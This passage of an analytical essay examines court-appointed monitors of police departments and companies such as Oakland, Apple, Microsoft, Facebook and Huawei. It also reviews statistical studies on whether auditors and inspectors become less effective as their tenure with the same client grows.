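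The department left oversight while still narrowly failing a test on which it had scored 64 per cent the year before. Orrick may have been right to release it, because a threshold that can keep a city under oversight for years over one or two cases is a poor guide to whether its police behave well. But he had started the trial period in 2022 believing the department was ready, and *Calif. Police Agency Nears End of Decades-Long Reform Oversight* reports that he has since said he "jumped the gun".

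### The charge that monitors prolong their own work

A court monitor has a financial incentive to keep finding faults, the reverse of a commercial auditor's, because his work ends when he reports that none are left. Armstrong based his lawsuit on this argument, which others had made before him. In 2014 city councilman Noel Gallo said the consultants had no interest in leaving. Kirkpatrick accused Warshaw of "milking" the city. Retired captain Ersie Joyner compared him to a teacher with a failing class: "If 20 people fail, you didn't teach."

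Armstrong puts the cost of the monitor, the compliance director and their experts at $17.8 million by 2020. Press estimates of Warshaw's yearly fees range from $800,000 to $1.78 million, and nobody has published a detailed breakdown that would settle the figure.

Chanin replied in 2014 that he had not seen the standards change, and that the city would already be in compliance if it put even a small part of the energy it spent complaining into reform. He later told KTVU, Police Magazine reported, that the fees were less than the city had been paying to settle police abuse claims. Rivera sided with Armstrong on his dismissal but found no evidence that money motivated Warshaw. In 2025 a state judge called the same allegation "speculative" and gave Armstrong one last chance to amend his claim. Rivera was reviewing the law firm's report, and the judge was deciding whether Armstrong had pleaded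 enough facts to proceed, so neither was auditing Warshaw.

Warshaw's conduct is better evidence. He passed the department in May 2026, although the disparities in discipline gave him an easy excuse not to if he had wanted to stay. The slip he reported that summer might have kept him in the job for another year, but it was a matter of arithmetic, and plaintiffs' lawyers would probably have noticed if he had left it out. This doesn't rule out a milder bias. A monitor with a secure income may feel no hurry, and may read an unclear requirement strictly without thinking about his fees, as the theory of moral seduction would predict.

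Another objection is that the oversight did not work. Cat Brooks, who runs the Oakland campaign group Anti Police-Terror Project, called it largely ineffectual in CBS News' *Historic federal monitoring of Oakland Police Department nearing its end*. Burris answered that changing a department's culture is slow and that violence and racial profiling have fallen. Brooks also thought that somebody should be watching the police. The Police Commission, which inherits that job, was facing a budget cut of nearly $1 million.

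### Maricopa County, under the same monitor

Warshaw has also monitored the sheriff's office of Maricopa County, Arizona, since 2014, which allows a rough comparison of two agencies under the same monitor. In 2013 a federal judge, Murray Snow, ruled that Sheriff Joe Arpaio's deputies had racially profiled Latino drivers. Oakland's leaders had mostly ignored their settlement, but Arpaio defied the court. His deputies kept detaining people on suspicion of immigration offences for about 18 months after Snow had ordered them to stop, and his chief deputy, Jerry Sheridan, disparaged the court's later reforms in a briefing to deputies. Snow held both men in civil contempt in 2016. Another judge convicted Arpaio of criminal contempt in 2017, and President Trump pardoned him within weeks.

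By then voters had replaced Arpaio, which the court could not do. His successor, Paul Penzone, promised to cooperate, and relations became civil. But the office still failed to finish its misconduct investigations on time, the backlog passed 2,000 cases, and in 2022 Snow held Penzone in contempt as well. By October 2023 Penzone was complaining that Warshaw stopped the office from working effectively, and at a public meeting that month a resident questioned Warshaw's pay. Penzone left office early in 2024, and that November voters elected Sheridan.

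The dispute is now largely about money. The county has blamed the court's orders for well over $200 million in spending. In 2025 budget analysts working for the monitor reviewed $226 million of it and concluded that the sheriff's office had wrongly attributed about 72 per cent to the case. If they are right, much of the public complaint about the cost of oversight in Maricopa is based on inaccurate accounts. But the monitor's own cost was in question, so a review by an independent accountant would have been more convincing.

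One monitor reported serious failures under both a sheriff who defied him and a successor who treated him courteously. This is some evidence that hostility towards him did not produce his findings. It also suggests that a new leader can quickly change the tone while officers continue to investigate their colleagues slowly or not at all.

### Los Angeles and a friendly monitorship

Monitoring went better in Los Angeles, which signed a consent decree with the Justice Department in 2001 after a scandal in which officers of the Rampart division framed and shot suspects. The monitor was Michael Cherkasky of the investigations firm Kroll. William Bratton, who became police chief in 2002, had worked on Kroll's monitoring team, and he used the decree to make changes he wanted anyway. The judge extended the decree once, in 2006, and ended it in 2009.

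That year three Harvard researchers, Christopher Stone, Todd Foglesong and Christine Cole, published *Policing Los Angeles Under a Consent Decree*, which drew on surveys of residents and officers and an analysis of the department's records. Eighty-three per cent of residents rated the department's work good or excellent, and serious uses of force had fallen every year since 2004. Some officers believed that the decree stopped them from doing their job, but stops of pedestrians and drivers had roughly doubled since 2002, and a larger share of them ended in arrest. However, one Black resident in ten said that almost none of the officers they met treated them with respect.

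The researchers credited the combination of strong leadership and strong oversight, which is sensible, but the study cannot show what either would have achieved alone. The doubling of stops disproves the claim that officers had stopped working, but people whom police stop twice as often may not consider that reform. Bratton requested the study, and a foundation that supports the department paid for it.

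Los Angeles looks most like capture of these cases. Bratton, the chief, came from the monitor's team, and when he left in 2009 he joined a company that Cherkasky ran. I know of no evidence that Cherkasky went easy on the department, and the 2006 extension suggests he did not. Still, a good result is harder to trust when the overseer and the chief move between the same firms. The Harvard surveys help because they measured the department without relying on Cherkasky's ratings.

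### Rikers Island and reports without effect

At Rikers Island, New York City's main jail complex, the monitor's reports were detailed and frequent, but for years they led to very little change. In 2015 the city settled a lawsuit over violence by guards, and the court appointed Steve Martin, a corrections specialist, as monitor. Martin's team cooperated with the city at first. In 2022, when lawyers for the detainees were pressing for a receiver, the team instead helped the city draw up an action plan, which Judge Laura Taylor Swain approved.

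Relations broke down in May 2023, when Martin told the court that the jail authorities had not promptly reported several serious incidents to him, and that the commissioner, Louis Molina, had urged him not to file a report about them. An overseer who relies on the overseen body to tell him about injuries is likely to be told less as conditions worsen.

Molina's successor restored contact, as Martin's team acknowledged. In November 2024 Swain still held the city in contempt of 18 provisions of her orders and found that force and violence in the jails were worse than when the settlement began. In May 2025 she ordered the appointment of an outside manager, who would answer to the court and have power over staffing, policy and discipline.

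The Oakland case had also run for nine years before lawyers asked for someone who could give orders. When a judge waits that long for reports to work, the city learns that it can ignore them. The argument for waiting is that an outsider with a manager's powers may run a jail no better than its own officials do, and that elected leaders lose control of the jail and are no longer blamed for its problems.

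### When the sponsor withdraws

A monitor's authority depends on other institutions, which can quickly withdraw their support, as the Justice Department did in 2025. Under President Biden, the department had negotiated consent decrees with Louisville and Minneapolis after the police killings of Breonna Taylor and George Floyd. No judge had approved either decree when the Trump administration took office. In May 2025 the department moved to drop both cases, and the courts dismissed them, so no federal monitor started work.

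Minneapolis kept an overseer for its police only because the city had a separate settlement with Minnesota's human rights department. A non-profit organisation, Effective Law Enforcement for All, still evaluates the police under that settlement. According to CBS News' *Latest Minneapolis police reform report praises training policies, accountability* (2026), the organisation's report on the six months to March 2026 praised the police department's training and criticised its backlog of internal investigations.

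Cleveland is the harder test, because a judge adopted its decree in 2015. In February 2026 the parties to the decree, the city and the Justice Department, jointly asked the judge to end it. The Justice Department described the police as reformed. The mayor, Justin Bibb, denied that politics had influenced the timing and cited figures from the court's monitor. Her team had reviewed 272 uses of force, nearly all from 2024, and judged the force reasonable and proportionate in 97 per cent of them, according to WVXU's *Cleveland files motion to terminate federal consent decree* (2026).

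The monitor was Christine Cole, one of the three Harvard researchers who had studied Los Angeles. In her next report, in March, she took no position on the motion. She found full compliance on force, crisis intervention and support for officers, but not yet in seven other areas, including searches, supervision and accountability, as News 5 Cleveland's *Monitor* reported. The city claimed only to have met the most important requirements.

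On 8 May, Judge Solomon Oliver refused the request to end the consent decree, writing that the city "has a ways to go". WYSO's *Judge rejects Cleveland’s request to end federal police consent decree* (2026) quotes the order's main passage. In October, Oliver kept the oversight in place until at least October 2028, over the objections of both parties (News 5 Cleveland, *Judge rules federal oversight of Cleveland must continue for two more years*).

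So a monitor can stay in place after the government that asked for her withdraws its support, if a judge has already adopted the decree and is willing to uphold it. Her position is still uncomfortable. Nobody who signed the Cleveland decree now wants it enforced, and the main local body defending it, the Community Police Commission, did not bring the case. Oakland never faced this problem because its plaintiffs were private citizens, whose lawyers stayed for 26 years and could file a motion whenever the city stalled. Their role was close to that of the third party Ayres and Braithwaite wanted involved. Private lawyers can tire too, and Chanin, one of the Oakland lawyers, told the court that he was "ready to go".

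In nearly all these places, the last unfinished item is how the police discipline their own officers. It held up Oakland and Maricopa, and it is on Cole's list in Cleveland. *Officer shortage, misconduct cases delay Baltimore consent decree* (Mann, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a judge gave it as a reason for not yet releasing Baltimore's police from their consent decree. It seems to be much easier to write a policy on force and train officers in it than to get them to judge each other.

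### Problems with learning from cases

Courts appoint monitors after scandals, when a department is near its worst, so some improvement would be likely even without a monitor. The famous cases are also unusual among monitorships. Oakland's attracts attention because it lasted 23 years, while one that ended on schedule gives journalists little to write about.

None of these histories has a comparison group. Police use of force fell in Los Angeles under the decree, but the Harvard study could not determine how much it would have fallen under Bratton without the decree. According to Armstrong's complaint, Oakland's police cut traffic stops by 60 per cent, but other cities may have cut theirs for their own reasons. Statistical studies that compare many cities handle this problem better, but they omit events like the motion for a receiver.

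The people who describe the Oakland case also had a stake in it. Chanin and Burris gave much of their careers to it and would naturally like it to have worked. Armstrong was suing for damages, Warshaw was being paid, and the city wanted to be free of the cost. I would give most weight to what they conceded against their own interest. Burris defended a chief of the department he had sued, Armstrong accepted that a captain had covered for a sergeant, and Warshaw signed the report that was likely to end his contract.

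## Case histories of monitors and assessors inside companies

Most companies that have had a monitor agreed to one as part of a settlement. A judge imposed one on Apple against its wishes after it lost a trial. Microsoft, Facebook and Huawei accepted their overseers and treated them more politely, but some of those overseers learned much more about the companies than others did.

### Apple and Michael Bromwich, 2013 to 2015

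In July 2013, federal judge Denise Cote ruled that Apple had conspired with five publishers to raise e-book prices. She ordered the company to improve its antitrust policies and training and to accept a monitor for two years, because it had given her little evidence that it was changing. *United States v. Apple Inc* (2015), the Second Circuit's appeal ruling on the monitorship, sets out the terms. The Justice Department and the states that had sued Apple proposed the candidates. Apple could object to them, but could propose its own only if the plaintiffs agreed. Cote chose the lawyer Michael Bromwich. Apple had to pay him on terms the plaintiffs approved, and only the court could remove him, on the same grounds that would disqualify a judge, such as bias.

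The monitor's formal access was wide. *Fourth Report of the External Compliance Monitor* (Bromwich, 2015) sets out his powers to copy any document, have Apple compile data for him, and interview any employee, who was entitled to have a lawyer present.

Apple and Bromwich fell out almost at once. Cote's order required Bromwich to assess Apple's policies as they stood 90 days after his appointment, and Apple took this to mean he should wait until then. Bromwich wanted to learn about the company first, and within six days he was asking to interview its directors. Apple's representatives answered that the directors were busy and that there was still "a lot of anger" about the case. Bromwich then wrote to the chief executive, Tim Cook, and later to the whole board, proposing to deal with them directly instead of through outside lawyers. The board never replied, and directors later told him they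 had considered it a matter for management. The appeal judges thought he had expected the welcome he was used to from organisations that had agreed to a monitor.

Bromwich's fees made his relationship with Apple worse. He proposed to charge $1,265 an hour, plus $1,025 an hour for a colleague who knew antitrust law, which Bromwich did not specialise in. His bill for the first two weeks was $138,432. When Apple called the fees unreasonable, he replied that Apple had no say in them. A mediator later helped them agree on $1,000 an hour for Bromwich.

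The appeal judges took Apple's complaint about Bromwich's fees seriously, though they did not think Apple was short of money. Bromwich negotiated his pay with Apple's opponents, who had also nominated him, and every extra interview earned him more. Any objection Apple made to his conduct also threatened the income of someone who worked for the trial judge. The appeal judges called this "a machine for making conflict, hostility and unhealthy appearances". They still left him in place, partly because any replacement would also have worked for a fee.

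The appeal judges were also troubled by how Bromwich defended himself. In December 2013 Apple asked Cote to suspend the monitorship, and the plaintiffs filed their own arguments along with a statement in which Bromwich criticised Apple. A monitor is supposed to work for the court, and the judges wrote that he should have filed the statement independently. Judge Jesse Furman, who agreed with the ruling, put much of the blame on Apple. The company could have sent any objection to the plaintiffs within ten days, and then to Cote if they did not settle it. Apple had mostly ignored this procedure, and Furman thought its grievances had grown worse as a result.

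The appeal court had already made a more important change in February 2014. It refused to suspend the monitorship, but only after the plaintiffs accepted a narrow reading of Bromwich's job. He could judge whether Apple's antitrust programme was suitable and how the company explained it to staff, but not investigate whether staff were obeying antitrust law. So he could watch the training for people who negotiated contracts, but could not check whether their contracts were legal.

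For most of the next year relations were workable, and by January 2015 Bromwich had interviewed every director. Relations soured again over a review he had recommended of where Apple's business was most likely to break antitrust law. Apple carried out the review but would not write down its conclusions or tell him what they were, arguing that doing so could end the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice. Bromwich agreed to settle for an account of how Apple had done the review and what it had changed as a result, but Apple later denied having promised to tell him about the changes. He did no interviews between late January and May. Apple also resisted his questions about how it had dealt with antitrust risks before launching Apple Music, although the answers he eventually got reflected well on the company.

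By the end, Bromwich thought Apple's antitrust programme was much stronger. The company had started with no formal procedures for antitrust compliance and now had a set that he considered well designed, "at least on paper". Apple had told him nothing about whether anyone used them. He also doubted that its new antitrust compliance officer was independent enough, because she reported to another Apple executive.

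In a joint letter with the states and Apple, the U.S. Department of Justice (2015) told Cote that Apple "never embraced a cooperative working relationship" and had cost the monitor extra time and resources. But it did not ask her to extend the monitor's term. Apple had adopted most of his recommendations, and its compliance officer would stay for at least three more years. As an employee, she could also see the legal advice that Apple had kept from him. In its part of the letter, Apple conceded that relations had been "rocky at times" but maintained that it had asserted its rights in good faith. Cote (2015) ended the monitorship that October in *Memorandum Opinion & Order* and credited the monitorship and her original order with a complete overhaul of Apple's programme.

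Apple's complaints were partly justified. It won a lower fee and a narrower scope, and Cote confirmed that employees could have lawyers at interviews. Apple also gained from stalling, because Bromwich got very little done in the first six months of a two-year term and Apple was still released on schedule. It is unknown whether the monitorship made Apple more law-abiding, since the narrowed order kept Bromwich from finding out.

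### Microsoft's Technical Committee, 2003 to 2011

Apple objected that Bromwich was working with its opponents, but Microsoft's overseers were meant to work with the other side. In 2001 an appeals court held that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, and the company settled with the Justice Department and some of the states that had sued it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002) set up a Technical Committee of three software experts to help enforce the settlement. Anyone who had worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the previous year was barred from the committee unless both sides agreed.

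The government and its allied states chose one member of the committee, Harry Saal, and Microsoft chose another, Franklin Fite, according to IT World Canada. Datamation's *Stritter Completes Microsoft Overview Committee* describes Fite as a former Microsoft executive. Saal and Fite chose the third member, Edward Stritter, an investor in internet companies. The members served 30-month terms and had offices at Microsoft's headquarters. They could interview any employee and read Microsoft's source code, which companies usually keep secret.

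Microsoft paid for the committee but could not dismiss its members. The federal government could have a member replaced for lack of diligence, but whoever had chosen that member would also choose the successor. Page and Childers (2009), in *Measuring Compliance with Compulsory Licensing Remedies in the American Microsoft Case*, describe the committee as an instrument of the plaintiffs, with no duty to referee disputes neutrally. Microsoft had agreed to this arrangement from the start, which may have prevented the kind of quarrel that Apple had with Bromwich.

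Most of the trouble came from the clause that required Microsoft to license its communications protocols, the rules by which Windows computers exchange messages with Microsoft's servers, so that other companies could build servers that worked equally well with Windows. Those companies needed accurate documentation, and Microsoft's was poor. The committee tested it by trying to write working software from it, and reported each error and omission.

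The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2006) shows that Microsoft was still struggling to correct its documentation more than three years after the settlement. Microsoft had 60 days to fix any problem that was blocking the committee's work. The committee found that only five of the first 58 proposed fixes fully solved the problem. Microsoft then assigned senior engineers to the task, and about two-thirds of the latest 37 fixes seemed to work. Robert Muglia, a senior Microsoft executive, nevertheless concluded that fixing problems one by one would not produce good documentation in the foreseeable future, and the company agreed to rewrite much of it.

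Microsoft also accepted a two-year extension of this part of the settlement and agreed not to charge licensees royalties until the plaintiffs judged the documentation substantially complete. Delay was therefore costly for Microsoft in a way that it was not for Apple. The plaintiffs said they did not consider Microsoft's failures wilful. The judge later extended most of the other terms, at the request of some of the states and against the wishes of the federal government. The settlement expired in May 2011.

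The committee did not become more lenient, although its members served for years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Microsoft Corporation Settlement Information* lists a May 2005 motion to reappoint all three, and the department asked the judge to extend their terms again in 2006. According to *United States of America et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2007), a progress report to the judge, the committee hired one firm to review how Microsoft had identified its protocols and another to work out how to search the Windows source code for protocols that the company had missed. The plaintiffs and Microsoft agreed that committee members could testify if this work led to a court dispute, although the settlement generally barred them from giving evidence.

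Page and Childers think the court asked too much. They argue that, in practice, the plaintiffs' engineers had to find no technical problems in the documentation, a standard no commercial software company would attempt to meet. They would have asked instead whether Microsoft responded well to the needs of the developers who were actually using the documentation. They also point out that the clause did not correspond to any violation the courts had found.

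The objection is reasonable and resembles the complaint in Oakland that a paid overseer can always find another fault. But it does not explain the early figures well, because a fix that leaves the problem unsolved is a failure by most standards. The committee alone, however, decided which fixes counted. It is harder to say how much developers needed better documentation. A later status report by the U.S. Department of Justice recorded 512,000 downloads of the documents and 50 companies with patent licences for the protocols. Neither figure shows whether Microsoft faced stronger competition as a result.

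### Facebook's privacy assessors

In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, accused Facebook of deceiving users about who could see their information. Facebook settled, and the resulting order required an outside professional to assess its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook paid the assessor and chose it, subject to the commission's approval. It hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and could hire another firm for the next assessment.

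Facebook's managers described the company's privacy controls, and the assessors tested whether those controls were in place and working, rather than starting from what could go wrong with users' data. Accountants usually check a company's claims about itself this way. The method can produce an accurate report that misses a serious danger, because assessors test only the controls that managers thought to list. Megan Gray, a lawyer who studied assessments under the commission's orders in 2018, criticised them for relying so heavily on what managers said.

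The Cambridge Analytica affair showed how much these assessments could miss. In 2014 an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, used a personality quiz on Facebook to collect data about the people who took it and their friends, and passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. It learned of the transfer from a newspaper in December 2015 and asked for the data to be deleted. PricewaterhouseCoopers's next assessment, covering the two years to February 2017, concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. The affair does not appear in the redacted version made public in 2018. The assessors may not have known about it, or may have thought it fell outside the controls they had to test.

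Facebook's assessors did catch at least one problem. In 2013 they found little evidence that the company checked how phone makers handled the user data they could access. The public version of the report omitted this finding, which came to light only in 2018, through Senator Ron Wyden. The Federal Trade Commission had received the full report and took no visible action. So even a better-informed assessor might have changed little unless someone at the commission was prepared to follow up.

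In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the 2011 order. The new order required assessors to gather and test evidence themselves rather than rely primarily on statements from management. It also banned Facebook from misleading the assessors, let the commission remove them, and required them to report every quarter to a committee of independent directors.

In 2023 the commission said that the new assessor had found many gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, and used this to argue for tighter restrictions. Facebook, by then renamed Meta, called the move a political stunt and pointed to the billions it had spent on privacy. The change in findings would make sense if the old rules had kept assessors from seeing problems. But Facebook had also changed assessors, and after the scandal any firm would have had good reason to be strict.

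### Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

The Chinese company Huawei went further than Facebook and employed its overseers. In 2010 it opened a centre in Banbury, England, to look for security weaknesses in the equipment it sold to British telephone and internet companies. Huawei's engineers there held British security clearances and could examine source code that the company did not show to its customers.

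In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself, because it employed the engineers at the British centre that checked its equipment for security flaws. The government kept the centre but gave GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, the leading role in choosing the centre's senior staff. It also set up an oversight board under a senior GCHQ official, with members from government, the telecoms industry and Huawei. Each year the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters, and the board published a report. Huawei could in principle have dismissed the engineers, but this would have endangered its sales in Britain.

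The board's early reports were reassuring, but in those of 2018 and 2019 it said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks. One reason was that the engineers could not confirm that the code they had examined in Banbury was the code running in British networks, so they could learn little about the networks' code from a clean result. They also found that one product contained 70 full copies of a common piece of security software, in four different versions, some of them old. The board blamed poor engineering, and Britain's cyber security agency said it did not believe the Chinese state was behind the defects.

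Huawei kept paying for the centre and promised to spend $2 billion on better engineering. It did not dispute the main findings, and nobody reported a breakdown like the one at Apple. The board's 2020 report still found no overall improvement.

This centre became harsher over the decade, so overseers do not always soften as they get to know a company. Its engineers may have learned where to look. Politics may also have played a part, because the United States was pressing Britain to exclude Huawei while the reports were becoming harsher. But political pressure does not explain the presence of 70 copies of the same software in a product.

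In July 2020 the government banned British telecoms companies from buying new Huawei 5G equipment and told them to remove any they already had by 2027. The centre had warned ministers about Huawei's engineering for years, but the government acted mainly because American sanctions had cut Huawei off from its usual chip suppliers.

### A hostile monitor and a cordial assessor

In these two cases, the overseers who got on better with the company were the less reliable. Facebook's assessors had no public quarrel with the company, but they reported that its controls worked while a serious misuse of data had gone unmentioned, and readers of their report could not tell what the assessors had not seen. Bromwich quarrelled with Apple for much of two years, but he could tell the judge which procedures were missing, which had improved and what Apple was refusing to show him.

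Bromwich was still far from fully informed. He lost months of interviews because Apple resisted, and the appeal court had kept him from examining the most important question. His legal right to documents and interviews, rather than hostility, helped him find information, as did reporting publicly to a judge.

The Microsoft and Huawei cases suggest that an overseer can be both informed and on reasonable terms with the company. In both, the overseers worked directly with the company's product, so they did not have to rely on managers' descriptions of it. Neither company could easily remove them, and in Microsoft's case the order stayed in force until the work was done. The companies' own engineers could also reproduce many of the faults, which left less to argue about. Whether a company's directors take antitrust law seriously is much harder to test, so part of the bad feeling at Apple may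 have come from the nature of the task.

These four cases show that a friendly overseer can be tough and that a hostile one can still learn something, but not how often either happens. Like Oakland's, they are famous and probably not typical. No one measured Apple's conduct separately, as a backcheck would have done, so Bromwich may have missed violations that have never come to light. The overseers also differed in many ways, including their powers, their tasks and the governments behind them, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of good relations.

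### What companies and monitors told interviewers

Interview studies cover more companies in less detail. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, spoke to representatives of 13 companies that had monitors under agreements with prosecutors. More than half had concerns about the monitor's cost, the scope of the work or how much of it the monitor had completed. They were also unsure how much the Justice Department would help to settle such disputes. Apple, by contrast, had a written procedure for objections, though it seldom used it.

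Companies may complain about monitors less than they would like to. Ford and Hess found that companies negotiating with prosecutors have little bargaining power, because refusing to settle could mean criminal charges, and that some may not dare to object for fear of seeming unrepentant. Many of the people they interviewed said that "nobody wants a monitor", because monitors disrupt the business. Apple had already lost its trial and had no deal to protect, so it could openly make complaints that other companies may keep to themselves.

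Monitorships can be very expensive. One stood to earn the consulting firm of John Ashcroft, a former attorney general, more than $50 million. Controversy over that appointment helped bring about the Justice Department's 2008 guidelines on choosing monitors.

Ford and Hess concluded that monitorships were much less ambitious in practice than the government's statements about them suggested. Prosecutors are supposed to consider a company's culture when they decide whether to charge it, but the agreements almost never included culture in the monitor's work. Slightly under half had the monitor check that the company was obeying the relevant federal laws. Two agreements from 2008 called for the monitor to understand how the original violation had happened but not to conduct an inquiry into it, which could leave the monitor dependent on the company's own account. The limits that Apple won in court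 were therefore common in agreements that companies had signed voluntarily.

Both complaints can be right. A monitor can charge a lot for work that never examines the conduct that caused the trouble. A broader scope would cost even more, unless the monitor dropped some of the checks on policies and training.

Outsiders rarely take part in setting the scope of a monitorship. Only one person told Ford and Hess that prosecutors had considered bringing a major shareholder into the negotiations. The prosecutors decided against it, apparently because they thought the shareholder cared more about finding fault than about reforming the company. Shareholders ultimately pay the monitor, so they have an interest in the cost and the result. A shareholder might have asked how anyone would know whether the monitorship had worked. The Government Accountability Office found in 2009 that the Justice Department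 had no measures for judging whether its agreements with companies were helping to reduce corporate crime.

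## Statistical studies of long relationships and of monitored bodies

Researchers have used records of thousands of audits and inspections to test whether overseers report less when they return to the same place. Others have compared police departments before, during and after federal oversight. None of these researchers could assign overseers at random, so each result depends on how good the comparison was.

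### Factory auditors and plant inspectors who return

Multinational brands that buy clothes, toys and electronics from factories abroad often hire private companies to check working conditions there. These audits can miss serious dangers. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked exits, at a factory in Pakistan that auditors had certified a few weeks earlier.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The researchers counted violations in areas such as child labour, pay, working hours and fire safety, and left out categories that auditors interpreted differently from country to country. They compared each factory with itself over time, so that lasting differences between factories, such as size or industry, could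 not distort the result.

When a team included someone who had audited the factory before, it reported 4 per cent fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of the average of 6.5. The auditing company chose its teams mainly by language and availability, so familiar auditors are less likely to have been sent to factories that were improving anyway.

The number of violations also fell with each successive audit, whoever did it. A factory's fourth audit found 2.8 fewer violations than its first, a drop about nine times as large as the effect of a returning auditor. Factories may have fixed the problems auditors pointed out, or they may have become better at hiding them. Short and colleagues adjusted for this decline. Attributing all of it to familiarity would greatly overstate familiarity's effect.

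Who paid for the audit mattered more than familiarity. Auditors found 8 per cent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did. A team whose best-trained member had taken seven extra courses reported only about one more violation. Teams also reported more violations when their longest-serving member had been at the auditing company longer, but each extra year added less, and the published estimates imply a peak at around nine years. So auditors seem to get better with general experience, but slightly worse with repeated experience of the same factory.

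All-female teams found about 6 per cent more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams about 7 per cent more. Auditors told the researchers that the workers, who were mostly women, spoke more openly to other women. If so, part of the difference comes from how much workers were willing to tell the auditors.

The main weakness of the study by Short and colleagues is that nobody rechecked the factories. The study treats an audit that lists more violations as a better one, but an auditor new to a factory may cite trivial faults that a returning auditor sensibly ignores. Managers at several auditing companies also thought that sending the same person back made an audit quicker and cheaper.

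*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) avoided this problem by using product recalls, a measure that does not come from the inspector. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, inspects the plants that make devices such as pacemakers, and manufacturers recall devices that turn out to be faulty. Ball told Cutting Tool Engineering, in *UI study*, that recalls are "hard to manipulate".

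The study covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants over seven years, according to the journal's announcement, published by DOTmed (2017). The researchers estimated how the risk of a recall changed with a plant's inspection history. An investigator's first inspection of a plant predicted later recalls well, but return inspections were much less predictive, Ball told Outsourcing-Pharma in *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017). The risk of a recall also rose with repeat visits, whatever the investigator concluded. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA* gives the increase as 21 per cent on the second visit by the same investigator and 57 per cent after the third.

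The larger figure is based on few cases. The study's appendix lists 1,570 repeat visits, but only 285 were an investigator's third or later visit to a plant. In nearly three-quarters of the repeat visits, the same investigator had done the previous inspection. If the FDA tended to send investigators back to plants with unresolved problems, those plants might have had more recalls under any inspector. The announcement's claim that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20 per cent, depends on familiarity being the cause of the extra recalls.

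Even so, the two studies are better evidence on familiarity than Grabosky and Braithwaite's survey of Australian regulators. The survey compared whole agencies, so differences between industries could easily hide or mimic an effect of familiarity.

### The first years of a financial audit

Most studies of accounting firms suggest the opposite. Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002), in *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports*, compared clients of the six largest accounting firms, matched by industry and size. Companies that had kept their auditor for two or three years had lower-quality reports than those that had kept it for four to eight. Quality did not decline at nine years or more.

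Carcello and Nagy (2004) took companies that the authorities had cited for fraudulent reporting between 1990 and 2001 and compared them with similar companies, and then with all the other companies for which they had data. Fraud was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's work for a company, and no more likely when the auditor had been there a long time. Congress had recently ordered a study of compulsory auditor rotation, and Carcello and Nagy quote its conclusion that rotation "may not be the most efficient way to strengthen auditor independence".

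These results do not prove that new auditors do worse, because bad accounts may cause short relationships. A company with dubious accounts is more likely to fall out with its auditor and hire another, and a company planning a fraud might prefer an auditor who does not yet know the business.

Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, avoided part of this problem. They studied companies that had published false figures, by mistake or on purpose, and later corrected them. For each company, they measured how long the auditor had served before the false figures first appeared and how many annual reports contained them. Because they measured tenure only up to the first false figures, it could not have been affected by how long the false figures lasted.

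Errors lasted longer under auditors with longer tenure. Compared with errors under auditors of medium tenure, they lasted about 9 per cent less time under new auditors and 6 per cent more under long-standing ones. During the first ten years, each extra year of tenure lengthened an error by about 2 per cent, or roughly a fifth between an auditor's first year and tenth. After ten years, further tenure made no clear difference.

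Singer and Zhang also used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, after the Enron scandal. Its clients had to find a new auditor whether or not they had quarrelled with the old one. Singer and Zhang compared former Andersen clients whose false figures dated from 2000 or 2001 with matched companies that had errors from the same period but kept their auditor. The Andersen clients corrected their errors sooner, as moral seduction predicts. But their new auditors also had an unusual reason to distrust everything Andersen had signed, so an ordinary change of auditor might achieve less.

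The study covers only errors that someone eventually found, so it leaves out the worst failures, the errors that nobody found. Singer and Zhang also did not know whether the company, the auditor or the regulator had found each error, so when a company corrected its own accounts, the study counts that as a success for its auditor.

Italy has required companies to change accounting firms since 1975. Because its auditors leave when their term ends, short relationships there are less often the result of a quarrel. Smith, in *The Effects of Auditor Tenure on Fraud and Its Detection*, cites research by Cameran and colleagues (2015), who found that the quality of Italian companies' reported earnings improved the longer the auditor stayed. This could be because auditors learn more about a company over time, or because the prospect of future fees puts less pressure on them as a fixed term runs out.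 The finding does not show which explanation is right, or that Italy would have been worse off without rotation.

### Knowledge and familiarity

An overseer who stays learns the business and gets to know the people. Knowledge helps the overseer find faults, but familiarity can make them slower to look for faults or report them. Which effect is larger depends partly on how hard the job is to learn. An auditor can learn to check a fire exit in an afternoon, so a return visit adds little knowledge, and even slight complacency shows up in the results. The accounts of an international bank take years to understand, and a first-year auditor may not know which questions to ask.

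Singer and Zhang describe two further studies that fit this explanation. Bell, Causholli and Knechel (2015) found that one large accounting firm's internal ratings of its own audits were lower for first-year audits than for later ones. Davis, Soo and Trompeter (2009) found lower quality in both the early and the late years of a relationship, as one would expect if learning matters more at first and familiarity matters more later. They found this pattern only before the US tightened its auditing laws in 2002. Johnson and colleagues found no late decline.

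The studies also measure different things. Carcello and Nagy asked when fraud occurs, and Singer and Zhang asked how long an error lasts. A new auditor may fail to prevent a false figure in the first year because it does not yet know the company, but be quicker to question that figure in the second. An auditor of twelve years may prevent most errors and still be slow to correct one it has missed.

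Incentives can also reverse the usual link between longer auditor tenure and better reports. *Auditor Tenure and Quality of Financial Reporting* presents evidence that this happens when a client exposes its auditor to a high risk of lawsuits. An average over all clients would hide the reversal.

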